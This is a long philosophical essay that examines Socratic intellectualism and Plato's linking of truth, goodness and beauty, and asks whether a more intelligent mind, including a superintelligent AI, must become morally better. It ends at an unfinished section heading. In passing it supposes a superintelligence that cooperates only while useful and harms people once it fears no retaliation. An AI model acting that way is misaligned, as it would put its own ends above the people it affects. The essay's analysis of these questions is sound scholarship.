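# Socrates and Plato on truth, goodness and beauty, and whether greater intelligence brings moral improvement

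## The claim, and the steps it needs

Socrates (469–399 BC) and Plato (about 424–347 BC) were Athenian philosophers who asked what makes a person good and whether knowledge has anything to do with it. Socrates spent his days questioning people in public about courage, piety and the state of their souls, until a jury condemned him to death for impiety and for corrupting the young. Plato, who was about twenty-five at the time, later wrote dialogues, conversations in which Socrates is usually the main speaker. In some of them, Socrates argues that virtue is a kind of knowledge and that nobody does wrong willingly. In the *Republic*, Socrates describes a highest object of knowledge, the Form of the Good, and says that the truth of everything else we can know depends on it.

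Some readers have come to expect from this that minds in general will become morally better as they become more intelligent. They attribute to Socrates and Plato the view that truth, goodness and beauty are the same thing, so that progress towards any one of them is progress towards all. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently revived this expectation, because what a mind far more intelligent than any human would want has become a practical question.

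### A guarantee or a tendency

The claim has a strong form and a weak one. In the strong form, enough intelligence guarantees good values, so no mind above some level of intelligence can be wicked. In the weak form, intelligence tends to improve values, so brilliant, wicked minds are rarer than they would otherwise be. A single clear counterexample should refute the strong form, although its defenders can reply that the person was not intelligent enough, and they then need to say where the threshold lies. Individual counterexamples don't refute the weak form, which has to be tested across many cases.

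The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh made the weak form of the claim in Arab News on 1 October 2026. He wrote that the most intelligent people one meets "tend to also be among the kindest, most generous and most peaceful", and asked whether a mind far above the human level might find cruelty and domination inefficient or self-defeating. He did not promise that it would, saying that nobody has observed intelligence at that scale and that catastrophe remains possible.

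Rafizadeh's piece conflates an observation about kind, bright people with a conjecture that cooperation is advantageous. The conjecture would give a clever mind a reason to cooperate only while cooperation served its ends, whatever those were, and a mind could cooperate for that reason without caring about anybody. Socrates also thought that wrongdoers harm themselves (*Crito* 47d–48a), but he meant damage to the wrongdoer's soul, whereas Rafizadeh means cycles of conflict that come back on the person who starts them. A mind powerful enough to fear no retaliation would escape the harm Rafizadeh describes, but not the harm Socrates describes, if that harm exists.

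Alan D. Thompson, a commentator on AI who earlier worked with gifted children, comes close to the strong form in his self-published paper *Solace* (2025), where he calls intelligence and goodness "united, inseparable". He discusses an exception, the bomber Ted Kaczynski, whose IQ he gives as 167, and attributes it to early trauma. Even with that explanation, Kaczynski is still an exception, so Thompson is left with a very strong tendency that something other than a lack of intelligence can break.

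A forum post of May 2026, *ASI motives and the ontonormative goods (re IABIED's core argument)*, argues that any artificial superintelligence (ASI) must come to value the true, the beautiful and the good. It responds to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect such a system to have goals alien to human beings. According to the post, a superintelligence needs accurate beliefs to act effectively, and a sense of beauty because elegance is a good guide to simple and general theories. It must also have a notion of the good, because a system that has to keep itself going must sort what is good for it from what is not.

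Of these arguments, the one about goodness seems the weakest, because what is good for a system may be terrible for everyone near it. The author insists that something wider than self-interest grows from this starting point, much as it did in people, but says little about how. The author also declines to promise that things will turn out well for humanity. So the post offers a guarantee about values but none about conduct, which is much less than most people hope for when they say a wiser machine would be kinder.

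### Intelligence, knowledge, virtue and the *kalon*

The claim depends heavily on what its words mean, and several of them are translations. For the claim to be worth testing, *intelligence* has to mean the ability to learn, reason and find effective means to ends, whatever those ends are. Rafizadeh says that his own definition "is not the traditional one", but he does not give it. If it includes some concern for the suffering of others, then his most intelligent people are kind by definition, and we can't conclude that a mind becomes kinder as it gets better at mathematics or strategy.

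*Moral wisdom* is knowing what is good and right and being disposed to act on it. Morally wise people are therefore disposed to behave well by definition, but whether intelligence brings moral wisdom is an open question.

When Socrates links *knowledge* to virtue, he sets a high standard for knowledge. He often compares virtue to *techne*, the expert skill of a doctor or navigator, who can explain what he does and keeps doing it properly when frightened or tempted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works* notes that scholars disagree about how seriously he meant the comparison, since he also doubted that anyone could teach virtue and may have used the comparison mainly to trip up those who claimed to. Either way, someone who correctly believes that cheating is wrong but cannot defend that belief does not have this kind of knowledge. The high standard makes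 it more plausible that knowledge produces good conduct, but less plausible that intelligence alone produces the knowledge.

*Virtue* translates *arete*, which means excellence, or whatever makes a thing good of its kind, so even a horse can have it. Socrates' contemporaries applied the word to any excellence that leads to success, and Socrates narrowed it to the condition of the soul that corresponds to health in the body. "Virtue is knowledge" can be read as proposing that being good at living, like being good at medicine, consists in knowing something. The phrase sounds odder in English because *virtue* suggests restraint or innocence.

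The hardest word is *kalon*, the Greek word that "beautiful" usually translates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Aesthetics*, "beautiful" is a natural translation when Plato speaks of a face, a body, a spoon or a statue, but elsewhere the word means something closer to "noble". The Athenian phrase *kalos kagathos*, literally "beautiful and good", described an upright and admirable man who fought well, whatever he looked like. The philosopher Christopher Janaway similarly holds that the word's central meaning, when applied to people and physical things, concerns visual attractiveness, while its wider use is closer to "admirable" or "fine". Its opposite, *aischron*, covers both the ugly and the shameful.

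Jonathan Fine, in *Beauty on Display*, disputes that the moral sense of *kalon* should come first when reading Plato. He argues that the concept makes sense only if beauty has priority in it, because it concerns the wish to appear beautiful, and to be admired, for one's virtue. On either view, calling good conduct *kalon* is close to a platitude in Greek, and some of the apparent boldness of the ancient position comes from translating it into English as the large and doubtful claim that goodness is beauty. Athenians did link good looks with goodness, though, and Socrates, who ancient writers agree was remarkably ugly, was an awkward case for them.

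### The argument in five steps

With the terms in place, the reasoning from intelligence to goodness goes like this:

1. Truth, goodness and beauty are one, or have so close a connection that grasping one leads to the others.
2. Intelligence improves a mind's grasp of truth.
3. That includes truth about what is good.
4. Whoever knows the good is moved to pursue it.
5. So a more intelligent mind will be a better one.

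Later sections test these steps, beginning with what Socrates and Plato argued for themselves.

Many modern defenders skip the opening step. The forum essay *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* starts from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. It argues against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. According to the essay, intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, so they tend to have true moral beliefs, and these restrain what they aim at. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, gives the intuition behind the step from true beliefs to true moral beliefs. Someone smarter should, other things being equal, be better at reasoning and learning, including moral reasoning and moral learning.

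Greater intelligence might not bring moral improvement, because talent does not always transfer. A gifted physicist may have no ear for poetry, and moral truth might be as far from physics as poetry is. The unity of truth, goodness and beauty would answer this worry. If truth and goodness are one, or lead to one another, a mind cannot get far in understanding one while staying ignorant of the other. This answer depends heavily on what "one" means.

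### Three meanings of "identified"

Somebody who identifies truth with goodness might mean that the two words have the same meaning, that they apply to the same things, or that either truth or goodness depends on the other. Suppose a town opens its park every day at sunrise and locks it at sunset. "Daytime" and "the hours between sunrise and sunset" have the same meaning, which anyone who understands both phrases can tell without visiting the park. "Daytime" and "the park's opening hours" apply to the same hours but differ in meaning, since the town could have chosen a different timetable. The opening hours also depend on the sun, and not the other way round, since the keeper unlocks the gate because the sun has risen.

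Plato recognized differences of this sort. In the *Euthyphro* (9e–11b), Euthyphro proposes that reverence is what all the gods love. Socrates objects that even if this description fits every reverent act, it leaves out what makes an act reverent. Modern scholars disagree in a similar way about Socrates' claim in the *Protagoras* that the virtues are one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gregory Vlastos took it to mean that whoever has one virtue has them all, so "brave" and "just" describe the same people. Terry Penner and Paul Woodruff took it to mean something stronger, that a single essence, wisdom or knowledge, underlies every virtue.

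"True" and "good" are unlikely to mean the same thing, at least in English. Someone who says it is true that the ship sank is not calling the sinking good. The other two meanings are more promising, but neither shows that grasping one thing *leads to* grasping the other, which the argument requires. A visitor who knows that it is daytime will not know that the park is open unless somebody has told her the rule. People also walk in the park all year without thinking about astronomy. Even if truth depends on goodness as the opening hours depend on the sun, a mind could keep learning truths indefinitely and never ask about their source. So a defender must show how one kind of knowledge leads to the other, as well as how the things known are connected. Plato described long routes from one to the other in the *Republic* and the *Symposium*.

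### From knowing to doing

Step 4, that whoever knows the good is moved to pursue it, can mean either that this knowledge gives some motive or that it gives a motive strong enough to prevail. Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily gives one some motive to do it. Dung's abstract for *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) presents moral realism together with internalism as one of two grounds for thinking that a superintelligence must have adequate goals. The other is that intelligence and moral reasoning depend on each other. But other motives can outweigh a moral one, as when a man wants to be honest but lies because he wants the money more. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* concedes in a note that if moral beliefs supply only a motive that others can outweigh, even a perfectly rational and intelligent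 agent might fail to be moral. Anyone who denies that moral beliefs motivate by themselves will reject the step on either reading.

Internalism is therefore not enough for the guarantee, which requires the more extreme view that Socrates defends in the *Protagoras* (352c, 358b–d), that nothing can overpower knowledge of what is best. This view rules out weakness of will (*akrasia*), which is acting against one's own judgement of what is best, at least for people who know what is best.

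The weak form requires less of each step but has a different problem, because a chain of tendencies does not always produce an overall tendency. Suppose that intelligence correlates at 0.5 with having true moral beliefs, and that having true moral beliefs correlates at 0.5 with behaving well. If intelligence affects behaviour only through moral belief, and the relations are linear, intelligence and good behaviour will have a small positive correlation of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If intelligence also affects behaviour in other ways, say by making people better at excusing themselves or avoiding detection, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1 given these figures alone. It is guaranteed to be positive only if the squares of the two original correlations add up to more than 1, which, if they are equal, requires each to be a little above 0.7. One reader who replied to the essay *If Moral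 Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* made the same objection without the arithmetic, saying that each premise gives only a direction of influence, possibly a weak one, and that this is not enough to conclude that superintelligent agents are "likely" to be moral.

### Whose argument is it?

It is difficult to attribute all of this to Socrates as well as Plato, because Socrates wrote nothing. His views are known only through other people, and those who knew him disagreed about him. In the *Clouds* (423 BC), the comic playwright Aristophanes portrayed him as the head of a school that teaches young men to argue their way out of debts. The soldier and historian Xenophon remembered him as a sensible adviser on practical matters. Plato's Socrates is by far the most interesting philosophically, which is one reason philosophers have preferred him, but that is little evidence that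 the portrait is accurate. Aristotle also wrote about Socrates, but he was born fifteen years after Socrates died and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates*, probably learned most of what he knew about him from Plato's circle.

Plato's Socrates also changes his views between dialogues. He supports the view that pleasure is the good in the *Protagoras* and opposes it in the *Gorgias*. From the 1950s on, Vlastos attributed such shifts to Plato's development. He argued that Plato set down what he took to be his teacher's philosophy in the early dialogues and later gave the same character doctrines of his own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates*, Vlastos eventually attributed ten theses to Socrates and ten incompatible ones to Plato. In 1997 John Cooper objected that nobody objectively knows the order in which Plato wrote the dialogues,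 and that sorting them into periods gives readers a preconception of what they will find. Many scholars now use "Socrates" to mean Plato's character and set aside the historical man. They cite passages by the page numbers and letters of an old standard edition, so *Protagoras* 352c refers to the same few lines in every translation.

The dispute matters here because the five steps come from different dialogues. Step 4, the claim that knowledge of the good cannot lose to passion, comes from the *Protagoras*, where the soul is a single thing, with nothing in it to rival reason. The Form of the Good, the doctrine behind step 1, comes from the *Republic*, where the soul has parts that can conflict. Aristotle adds that Socrates, unlike Plato, did not treat the general natures he asked about as existing apart from particular cases (*Metaphysics* 1078b), which would mean that the Forms are Plato's.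 If Vlastos was roughly right, Socrates supplied step 4 but never held the doctrine behind step 1, and by the time Plato wrote that doctrine down, he had given up the view of the soul that made step 4 seem plausible.

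## Socrates: virtue is knowledge, and no one does wrong willingly

Socratic intellectualism is the view that virtue is a kind of knowledge and that all wrongdoing comes from ignorance. Most people think they remember counterexamples from their own lives, such as taking a drink or telling a lie that they knew they would regret, but Socrates thought they misdescribe these cases. Plato presents Socrates' arguments in several dialogues, and the simplest argument is about desire.

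### Wanting what seems good

In Plato's *Meno* (77b–78b), a young aristocrat named Meno proposes that virtue is desiring fine things and being able to get them. Socrates replies that the desire cannot distinguish good people from bad ones, because everybody wants good things. He asks about the people who seem to want something bad:

1. Some of them think that the bad thing is good. They want something good and are mistaken about what it is.
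2. The others recognize that it is bad, which means that they expect it to harm them. (If they expected a benefit, they would not have recognized it as bad.)
3. People are miserable in proportion to the harm they suffer.
4. Nobody wants to be miserable.
5. So nobody wants a bad thing while knowing that it is bad.

"Bad" here means bad for the person who gets it. So the argument shows at most that nobody wants to harm himself, and a thief could accept that and go on stealing. Socrates also needs the premise that wrongdoing harms the wrongdoer, which he defends in the *Gorgias*. Nor does 5 follow from 4, because a smoker who does not want lung disease may still want a cigarette while knowing that it makes lung disease more likely.

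Socrates says that if everyone has the same desire for good things, one person can be better than another only in the ability to get them (78b–c). The people who are cleverest at getting good things would then be the most virtuous, much like the modern expectation. But Socrates rejects this almost immediately by getting Meno, who counts gold, silver and high office as good things, to admit that acquiring them unjustly is vice, however skilfully someone does it (78c–e).

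### Overcome by pleasure

Plato's *Protagoras* deals with the smoker. Socrates is talking to Protagoras, a sophist, which means a travelling teacher who took fees, in his case for teaching people to manage their affairs well. Most people, Socrates says, think that a man can have knowledge and not be governed by it, because anger, pleasure, pain, love or fear drags it about like a slave (352b–c). They say that he knows what is best but pleasure overcomes him. Socrates imagines questioning these people, and Protagoras agrees to the answers on their behalf:

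1. People call overindulgence in food, drink and sex bad only because it leads later to disease and poverty, which are painful. They call surgery and military training good only because these lead later to pleasure or to relief from pain (353c–354b).
2. They cannot name any other standard. So for them "good" is another name for pleasure, and "bad" for pain (354b–355b).
3. Their explanation therefore amounts to saying that a man does what is bad, knowing that it is bad, because something good overcomes him. As the good is smaller than the bad, he has simply accepted a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good (355c–e).
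4. A pleasure or pain is no smaller for being further off, but distant things look smaller than near ones (356a–c).
5. So he made a bad exchange because he misjudged the sizes, and skill in measurement would have saved him. What people call being overcome by pleasure is really ignorance (356c–357e).

An example with money makes it easier to see why Socrates finds 3 absurd. Suppose a man cares only about money and knows that one envelope contains £10 and another £25. If he takes the £10, we can't explain his choice by saying that the £10 overcame him, because the other envelope held more of the only thing he cares about. The natural explanation is that he was wrong about what was in the envelopes after all.

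For example, an evening's drinking might bring 10 units of pleasure now and 25 units of pain tomorrow (the numbers are not Plato's), but the pain looks like only 6 because it is further off.

| | Pleasure now | Pain later | Balance | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it looks from the bar | 10 | 6 | +4 | Drink |
| After correct measurement | 10 | 25 | −15 | Stay sober |

The drinker doesn't need to measure very accurately to stay sober. Tomorrow's pain only has to look larger than 10, which is 40% of its true size. In both rows he does what looks best to him, so he doesn't act against his own judgement in either.

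Ordinary people will object that they have often had the second row clearly in mind and drunk anyway. Socrates can reply that appearances make us change our minds back and forth (356d). In the morning the drinker judges that he should stay sober, at the bar he judges that one evening won't hurt, and the next day he returns to his first opinion. He always acts on the opinion he has at the time. This also explains why Socrates can say that nobody acts against what he merely *thinks* is better (358b–c) and still regard knowledge as special, because knowledge does not change at the bar as a mere opinion can.

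This seems right about many cases, but probably not all. The moon looks larger near the horizon even to someone who has measured it. Similarly, a drinker might know that the pain will be 25 but still feel as if it will be 6, and act on the feeling. Socrates says that measurement would take away the appearance's power (356d–e), but that is true only if our judgement alone moves us. Plato later gave up that assumption when he divided the soul into parts, and Aristotle thought that Socrates' conclusion plainly conflicted with experience.

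### Does Socrates believe that pleasure is the good?

The argument relies heavily on step 2. If pleasure and goodness are different things, a man can knowingly give up some goodness to get more pleasure, and "pleasure overcame him" becomes a sensible explanation. Socrates knows this, and he tells his imaginary opponents that they can still take back their answers if they can find any good other than pleasure (354e–355a).

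Some evidence suggests that Socrates accepts the premise himself. He suggests that things are good in so far as they are pleasant before he brings in the opinions of the many, while Protagoras prefers to say that some pleasant things are not good (351c–d). Later he gets Protagoras and two other sophists to agree that the pleasant is good (358a). But he attacks the same view in the *Gorgias*. He also may not be sincere, because his conclusion promotes the three sophists' services. He scolds the public for not paying them to cure its ignorance (357e), although he has said that he doubts virtue can be taught.

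Some scholars doubt that Socrates is committed even to the conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he may be showing Protagoras what follows if virtue is teachable, as Protagoras claims. But the encyclopedia adds that Plato maintained from the *Apology* to the *Laws*, his last work, that nobody errs voluntarily. So it seems more likely that Socrates believed the conclusion for other reasons and used a premise about pleasure that his opponents couldn't easily give up. In that case the argument works only against people who think pleasure is the only good.

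The premise causes trouble when Socrates applies it to courage. He argues that cowards refuse to go to war because they don't know that going is finer, better and more pleasant, and he concludes that courage is the knowledge of what is and is not to be feared (359e–360d). It is hard to believe that marching to a likely death is the more pleasant choice, since a dead man has no later pleasures to count in its favor. Protagoras stops answering, and Socrates has to coax him into finishing the argument. In the *Laches* (199e), Socrates rejects a similar definition because it fails to distinguish courage from the other virtues.

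### Tyrants who don't do what they want

In Plato's *Gorgias* (466a–468e), Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric, objects that even if people always pursue what they think is good for them, some benefit from murder. He says that orators have great power because, like tyrants, they can kill, banish or rob anyone they please. Socrates answers that both have almost no power, because they do what seems best to them but hardly ever what they want.

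He argues for this by distinguishing means from ends. A patient who swallows a nasty medicine wants to be healthy, and a merchant who goes on a dangerous voyage wants to be rich. Neither wants the medicine or the voyage for its own sake. Likewise, a tyrant kills a man because he thinks it will make him better off. If it in fact makes him worse off, the killing does not get him what he wants.

Polus could have pointed out that "want" has two senses. Someone who drinks from a glass of poison, thinking it is wine, wants to drink what is in the glass but does not want to drink poison. The tyrant does what he wants in the first sense, and his victims are harmed whether or not he also does what he wants in the second. Still, Socrates has shown how a man can be very effective at reaching his goals and ignorant about whether they are worth reaching.

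Polus then offers a real example, Archelaus, the ruler of Macedonia (470d–471d). Archelaus invited his uncle and cousin to dinner, got them drunk, drove them away by night and murdered them. He then drowned his seven-year-old half-brother, the rightful heir, in a well, and told the boy's mother that he had fallen in while chasing a goose. Archelaus planned these crimes capably, and Socrates does not suggest that he was stupid. Socrates says that anyone who is unjust is wretched, and that doing wrong is the greatest of evils (469b, 470e). On this view, Archelaus' mistake was to think that gaining the throne was worth committing murder.

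So Socrates' position depends on whether injustice harms the unjust person, and his argument that it does (474c–475e) is weak. Polus concedes that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it. Socrates says that we call things fine either because they are useful or because they give pleasure to those who look at them, so shameful things must be harmful or painful. Since doing wrong is not more painful than suffering it, he concludes that it is more harmful, and therefore worse for the wrongdoer. But the pleasure he mentions is felt by onlookers. A murder could likewise be shameful because it horrifies everyone who hears about it, or because it harms the city, without harming the murderer.

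Without this premise, Socratic intellectualism is only a theory of prudence. People who knew more would make fewer mistakes about their own interests, but they would treat others justly only when doing so served those interests.

### Wisdom and quick learning

Later in the *Meno* (87c–89a), Socrates says more about the knowledge he has in mind. He argues that virtue is always beneficial. Health, strength, beauty and wealth benefit us when we use them rightly and harm us when we don't. The same is true of qualities of the soul that are not themselves knowledge. Courage without good sense, for example, is only boldness, which harms the person who has it. Whatever the soul attempts turns out well when wisdom guides it and badly when folly does. Since virtue is a quality of the soul and never harms us, Socrates concludes that it must be wisdom, "either wholly or partly".

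The last two words are a sensible precaution, because if courage is beneficial only when wisdom directs it, wisdom is necessary for virtue, but virtue might need something else too. Later in the dialogue Socrates weakens the argument further by pointing out that a man with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa will guide travellers there as well as one who knows the way (97a–b). Knowledge is better mainly because it lasts, whereas people tend to lose correct opinions unless they work out the reason for them (97e–98a).

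In the *Meno*, Socrates' list of qualities that can harm us includes *eumathia*, ease in learning, which W. R. M. Lamb translates as "intelligence" and Benjamin Jowett as "quickness of apprehension" (88a–b). Socrates says that *eumathia*, like memory, is profitable with good sense and harmful without it. So in the dialogue where he argues most directly that virtue is wisdom, he holds that a foolish person can misuse something very close to intelligence.

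The *Protagoras* comes closer to the modern expectation that greater intelligence brings moral improvement. If virtue were skill in measuring future pleasures and pains, a better forecaster would be more virtuous, other things being equal, and intelligence certainly improves forecasting. But this depends on the doubtful premise that pleasure is the good. Without that premise, a person also needs to know what is worth measuring, and Socrates never says that quick learners find this out sooner than others.

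### What Xenophon remembered

Xenophon, like Plato, attributes the doctrine to Socrates. In the *Memorabilia*, Socrates says that "Justice and every other form of Virtue is Wisdom" (3.9.5). He argues that just and virtuous actions are fine and good, that anyone who knows what is fine and good will never choose anything else, and that anyone who does not know it will fail even if he tries. When someone asks whether people who know what they should do and do the opposite are wise but vicious, Socrates says they are unwise as well as vicious, since everybody chooses what he thinks is most to his advantage (3.9.4).

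This agrees with Plato about the doctrine but adds little support for it, because it assumes the disputed claim that nobody who knows the good will choose anything else. Another conversation (4.6.6) shows the difficulty more clearly. Xenophon's Socrates argues there that just people do what the laws command, that those who know what they must do never think they must not do it, and that nobody does other than what he thinks he must. He concludes that anyone who knows the laws will be just. But a conscientious objector knows what the law commands and thinks he must not do it, and a tax cheat knows what it commands but doesn't much care about obeying it.

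Xenophon also reports a conversation about goodness and beauty (3.8). Aristippus, one of Socrates' followers, asks him whether he knows of anything good, hoping to catch him out. Socrates asks whether he means good for a fever, for sore eyes or for hunger, and says that he neither knows nor wants to know of any good thing that isn't good for something. He says that beauty also depends on use, so a shield that is beautiful for defence is unlike a javelin that is beautiful for throwing, and that things are good and beautiful in relation to the same uses. Even a dung basket is beautiful if it is well made for its purpose, he says, and even a golden shield is ugly if it is not.

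This Socrates does identify goodness with beauty, but he makes both depend on a purpose, says nothing about truth, and does not ask whether the purpose is good. By this standard, a well-made instrument of torture is both beautiful and good for its use. Someone with a perfect eye for this kind of beauty would therefore know which tools work, but might still do terrible things with them.

### The good man who does wrong on purpose

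In Plato's *Hippias Minor*, Socrates discovers that skills raise the same problem as tools. The sophist Hippias admires honest Achilles and despises wily Odysseus. He says liars are intelligent and know very well what they are doing, which is why they do harm (365e). Socrates asks who could lie most reliably about three times seven hundred. The expert in arithmetic could, because an ignorant man trying to lie might give the right answer, 2,100, by accident (366c–367a).

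He then collects cases in which doing badly on purpose shows more ability than doing badly by mistake. A runner who runs slowly on purpose is better than one who can't go any faster. The same is true of a wrestler who lets himself be thrown and an archer who misses on purpose. Even a doctor who harms his patients on purpose understands medicine better than one who harms them by accident. Socrates then says that justice must be a power of the soul, or knowledge, or both. So the soul with more power and knowledge is more just, and when it does wrong it does so on purpose. It follows that the person who does wrong willingly, "if there be such a man", is the good man (373c–376b). Hippias says he can't agree, and Socrates says he can't agree with himself either.

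The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Socrates gives no direct hint about how to escape this conclusion, though the clause "if there be such a man" looks like one. If nobody does wrong willingly, no such man exists and the conclusion applies to no one. Konstantinos Stefou's *Does the Good Man Do Injustice Voluntarily?* defends the dialogue along these lines. It argues that the just man could commit injustice skilfully but does not want to, so the *Hippias Minor* does not contradict what Socrates says elsewhere.

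That seems to be the best defence available, but it makes it harder to claim that knowledge is enough for virtue. A doctor can use his knowledge to heal or to poison, depending on what he wants. If justice is knowledge of the same kind, then the just man's good behaviour comes partly from a desire for the good that he did not get from his knowledge. Socrates can reply that everybody already desires the good. In the *Protagoras* (358c–d) he says that it is not in human nature to go willingly after what one thinks is bad. So his view that knowledge is enough depends on a claim about human nature, and he never argues that knowledge would be enough for a mind with different desires.

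The other solution is to deny that justice is a skill. That would remove the puzzle, but Socrates would lose the comparison with doctors and navigators that made "virtue is knowledge" plausible.

### The knowledge Socrates said he lacked

Socrates told his jury that he had no wisdom to teach (*Apology* 20c), and that everyone he had questioned who claimed to be wise had turned out not to be (21b–23b). If expert knowledge of virtue requires definitions that survive his questions, his denial was sincere, because nobody in the early dialogues clearly produces one. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that either he really lacked such definitions or, as some scholars believe, he was being ironic.

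Socrates' high standard for knowledge protects his theory from easy counterexamples. Archelaus doesn't count as someone who knew better, because he could not have defended his idea of the good against Socrates. But if nobody has this knowledge, we also can't check whether a person who had it would always behave well.

Scholars also disagree about how far Socrates attributes wrongdoing to ignorance. According to the same encyclopedia, Terry Penner, Christopher Rowe and Naomi Reshotko hold that for Socrates the only injuries a soul can suffer are ignorance and false judgement. Others, including Roslyn Weiss and Paul Woodruff, think the injury is a break in the soul's order or unity. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith take a middle position, that such a break comes with ignorance or false belief. If the injury is wholly or partly disorder, better information may not be enough to cure it.

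In her book *Open Socrates* (2025), the philosopher Agnes Callard defends Socrates as a guide for people today. She urges readers to have conversations in which one person makes claims and the other tries to refute them. She tells them that their lives have "no space for the question" of why they do what they do, and that their thinking about how to live stays close to how they already live. If she is right, the bad behaviour of clever people is weak evidence against Socrates, because most of them have never seriously tried to find out what is good.

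The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Book Review: Open Socrates*, replies that people should act on ready-made answers most of the time and could reconsider them whenever they liked. He thinks people avoid reconsidering them because they reasonably fear that it would make their lives worse, or at least no better.

Socrates' companions are a harder problem for his defenders. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Alcibiades, whom Socrates loved, went over to Sparta and later dealt with Persia, and how Critias led the Thirty, a group of oligarchs who executed wealthy Athenians and seized their property. Both men had talked with Socrates, who said that he could not be held responsible for what his listeners did (*Apology* 33a–c). A defender can add that these two gave up inquiry too early. Socrates never gave it up, and he refused when the Thirty ordered him to help bring in a general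 named Leon for execution. Yet by his own account he still lacked the knowledge that he thought virtue consisted in. He acted on a conviction, tested in many conversations, that one must never do wrong (*Crito* 49a–b).

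## What Plato says about truth, goodness and beauty

Socrates could argue, without mentioning beauty, that nobody does wrong willingly. The idea that truth, goodness and beauty are one comes from other passages in Plato, but he never says outright in them that the three are the same. He usually connects two at a time, and he does not always identify them in the same sense, so each passage needs to be read separately.

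### Good things and beautiful things

In Plato's *Symposium*, the guests at a drinking party take turns praising love. Agathon, the host, praises Love as a beautiful god. Socrates gets him to agree that we desire what we lack, so Love, who desires beautiful things, must lack them. Agathon also agrees that good things are beautiful, and Socrates concludes that Love lacks good things as well (201c).

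This argument needs only the premise that every good thing is beautiful. Socrates and Agathon don't also agree that every beautiful thing is good, as Gabriel Richardson Lear points out in *Permanent Beauty and Becoming Happy in Plato's Symposium*. Someone could accept everything Agathon accepts and still think a panther is beautiful without being good.

Socrates then reports what he once learned about love from Diotima, a wise woman from Mantinea. She asked him what a lover of beautiful things will have once they are his, and he couldn't answer. When she replaced "beautiful" with "good", he easily answered that the lover will be happy (204d–205a). Suzanne Obdrzalek (2010), in *Moral Transformation and the Love of Beauty in Plato's Symposium*, calls the substitution a sleight of hand because Diotima gives no reason for it. Lear thinks Diotima is only offering her pupil an easier question and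 isn't inferring anything.

On either reading, the exchange suggests that the words differ in meaning. If "beautiful" and "good" were synonyms, it would be odd for Socrates to find one question hard and the other easy. The swap supports at most the view that the words apply to the same things. Soon afterwards, Plato gives goodness and beauty different roles in love. Diotima says that love is the desire to have the good for ever (206a), and that it works by "begetting" in the presence of beauty, which acts like a midwife (206b–e). She adds that Socrates was wrong to think love is of the beautiful, a correction that would make no sense if she could still swap the words.

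The Symposium also gives an example of beauty without truth. Socrates lavishly praises the beauty of Agathon's speech, but he thinks the speech is quite untrue (198b–199a). Plato could say that the speech only seemed beautiful, but then the beauty that people notice is a poor guide to truth.

In the *Hippias Major*, however, one definition of beauty leads Socrates to conclude that the beautiful is not good and the good is not beautiful (297a–c). He and Hippias try defining the beautiful as the beneficial, meaning whatever produces good (296e). That makes beauty the cause of the good, as a father is the cause of his son, and a cause is not its effect, just as a father is not his son. Hippias can't accept the conclusion, and Socrates says he likes it less than anything else they have said, so they abandon the definition.

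They may have given up too soon. A cause must be distinct from its effect, but it can share a quality with it, as a fire that heats a pan is itself hot. Beauty could therefore produce goodness, be distinct from it, and still be good. The argument does show that beauty and goodness must be two different things if one explains the other.

### The Good and the sun

In the *Republic*, Socrates tells Plato's brother Glaucon that the rulers of a good city must know the Form of the Good. A Form is an unchanging nature that many particular things share, as beautiful things share in Beauty itself. Socrates won't say what the Good is, and offers a comparison instead. He begins by mentioning Beauty itself and the Good itself as separate examples of Forms (507b).

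Hearing needs only an ear and a sound, Socrates says, but sight needs something besides an eye and a coloured object. It needs light, which comes from the sun. The sun is not sight, although it causes sight and we can see it. The Good has a similar place among the things that we can think about but not see:

| The visible world | The world of thought |
|---|---|
| The sun | The Form of the Good |
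| Light | Truth |
| Coloured things | The Forms |
| The eye's power to see | The mind's power to know |
| Clear sight by day | Knowledge |
| Dim sight at night | Opinion about things that come into being and perish |
| The sun makes things grow, but is not itself growth | The Good gives the Forms their being, but is itself beyond being |

The most important lines for the supposed identity are 508e–509a. Socrates says there that the Good is the cause of knowledge and truth, and that although both are beautiful, the Good is different from them and more beautiful still. He adds that knowledge and truth are like the Good but neither is the Good, just as light and sight are like the sun but are not the sun.

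The passage supports the view that truth depends on the Good, but not the reverse. It also rules out the simplest version of the identity, that truth and the Good are the same thing. Socrates calls the Good more beautiful than truth, and later adds that it is the cause of everything right and beautiful (517c), so beauty depends on it too.

It is hard to see how truth could depend on goodness. Paul Shorey, who translated Plato's *Republic* in the 1930s, suggests in his notes that we understand a thing only when we know its purpose. Someone could measure a rudder and list its materials, but he wouldn't understand it without knowing that it is for steering and what it is to steer well. This account works for tools and laws, but not obviously for prime numbers or a lump of granite. Shorey extends it to nature by supposing that a divine mind made the universe for a purpose. Anyone who thinks that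 granite has no purpose will need another account. Socrates admits that he is leaving a great deal out (509c).

Shorey also calls truth, being and the good "virtual synonyms", and warns readers not to take Plato's rhetoric too literally. But Socrates' statement that truth is not the Good reads like a deliberate correction, so it is hard to dismiss as rhetoric.

Socrates' next example shows that a mind can learn many truths without learning about their source. Geometers start from assumptions about odd and even numbers, figures and angles, treat them as obvious, and reason down to their conclusions (510c–d). They reason well about real objects of thought, but they never go back to what their assumptions rest on. Doing that requires *dialectic*, which here means questioning each assumption until one reaches a starting point that needs no further support (511b). The future rulers see the Good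 only at fifty, after years of mathematics, five years of dialectic and fifteen of public service (539e–540a). Plato evidently didn't expect able geometers to reach the Good just by doing more geometry.

### Passages that name three things

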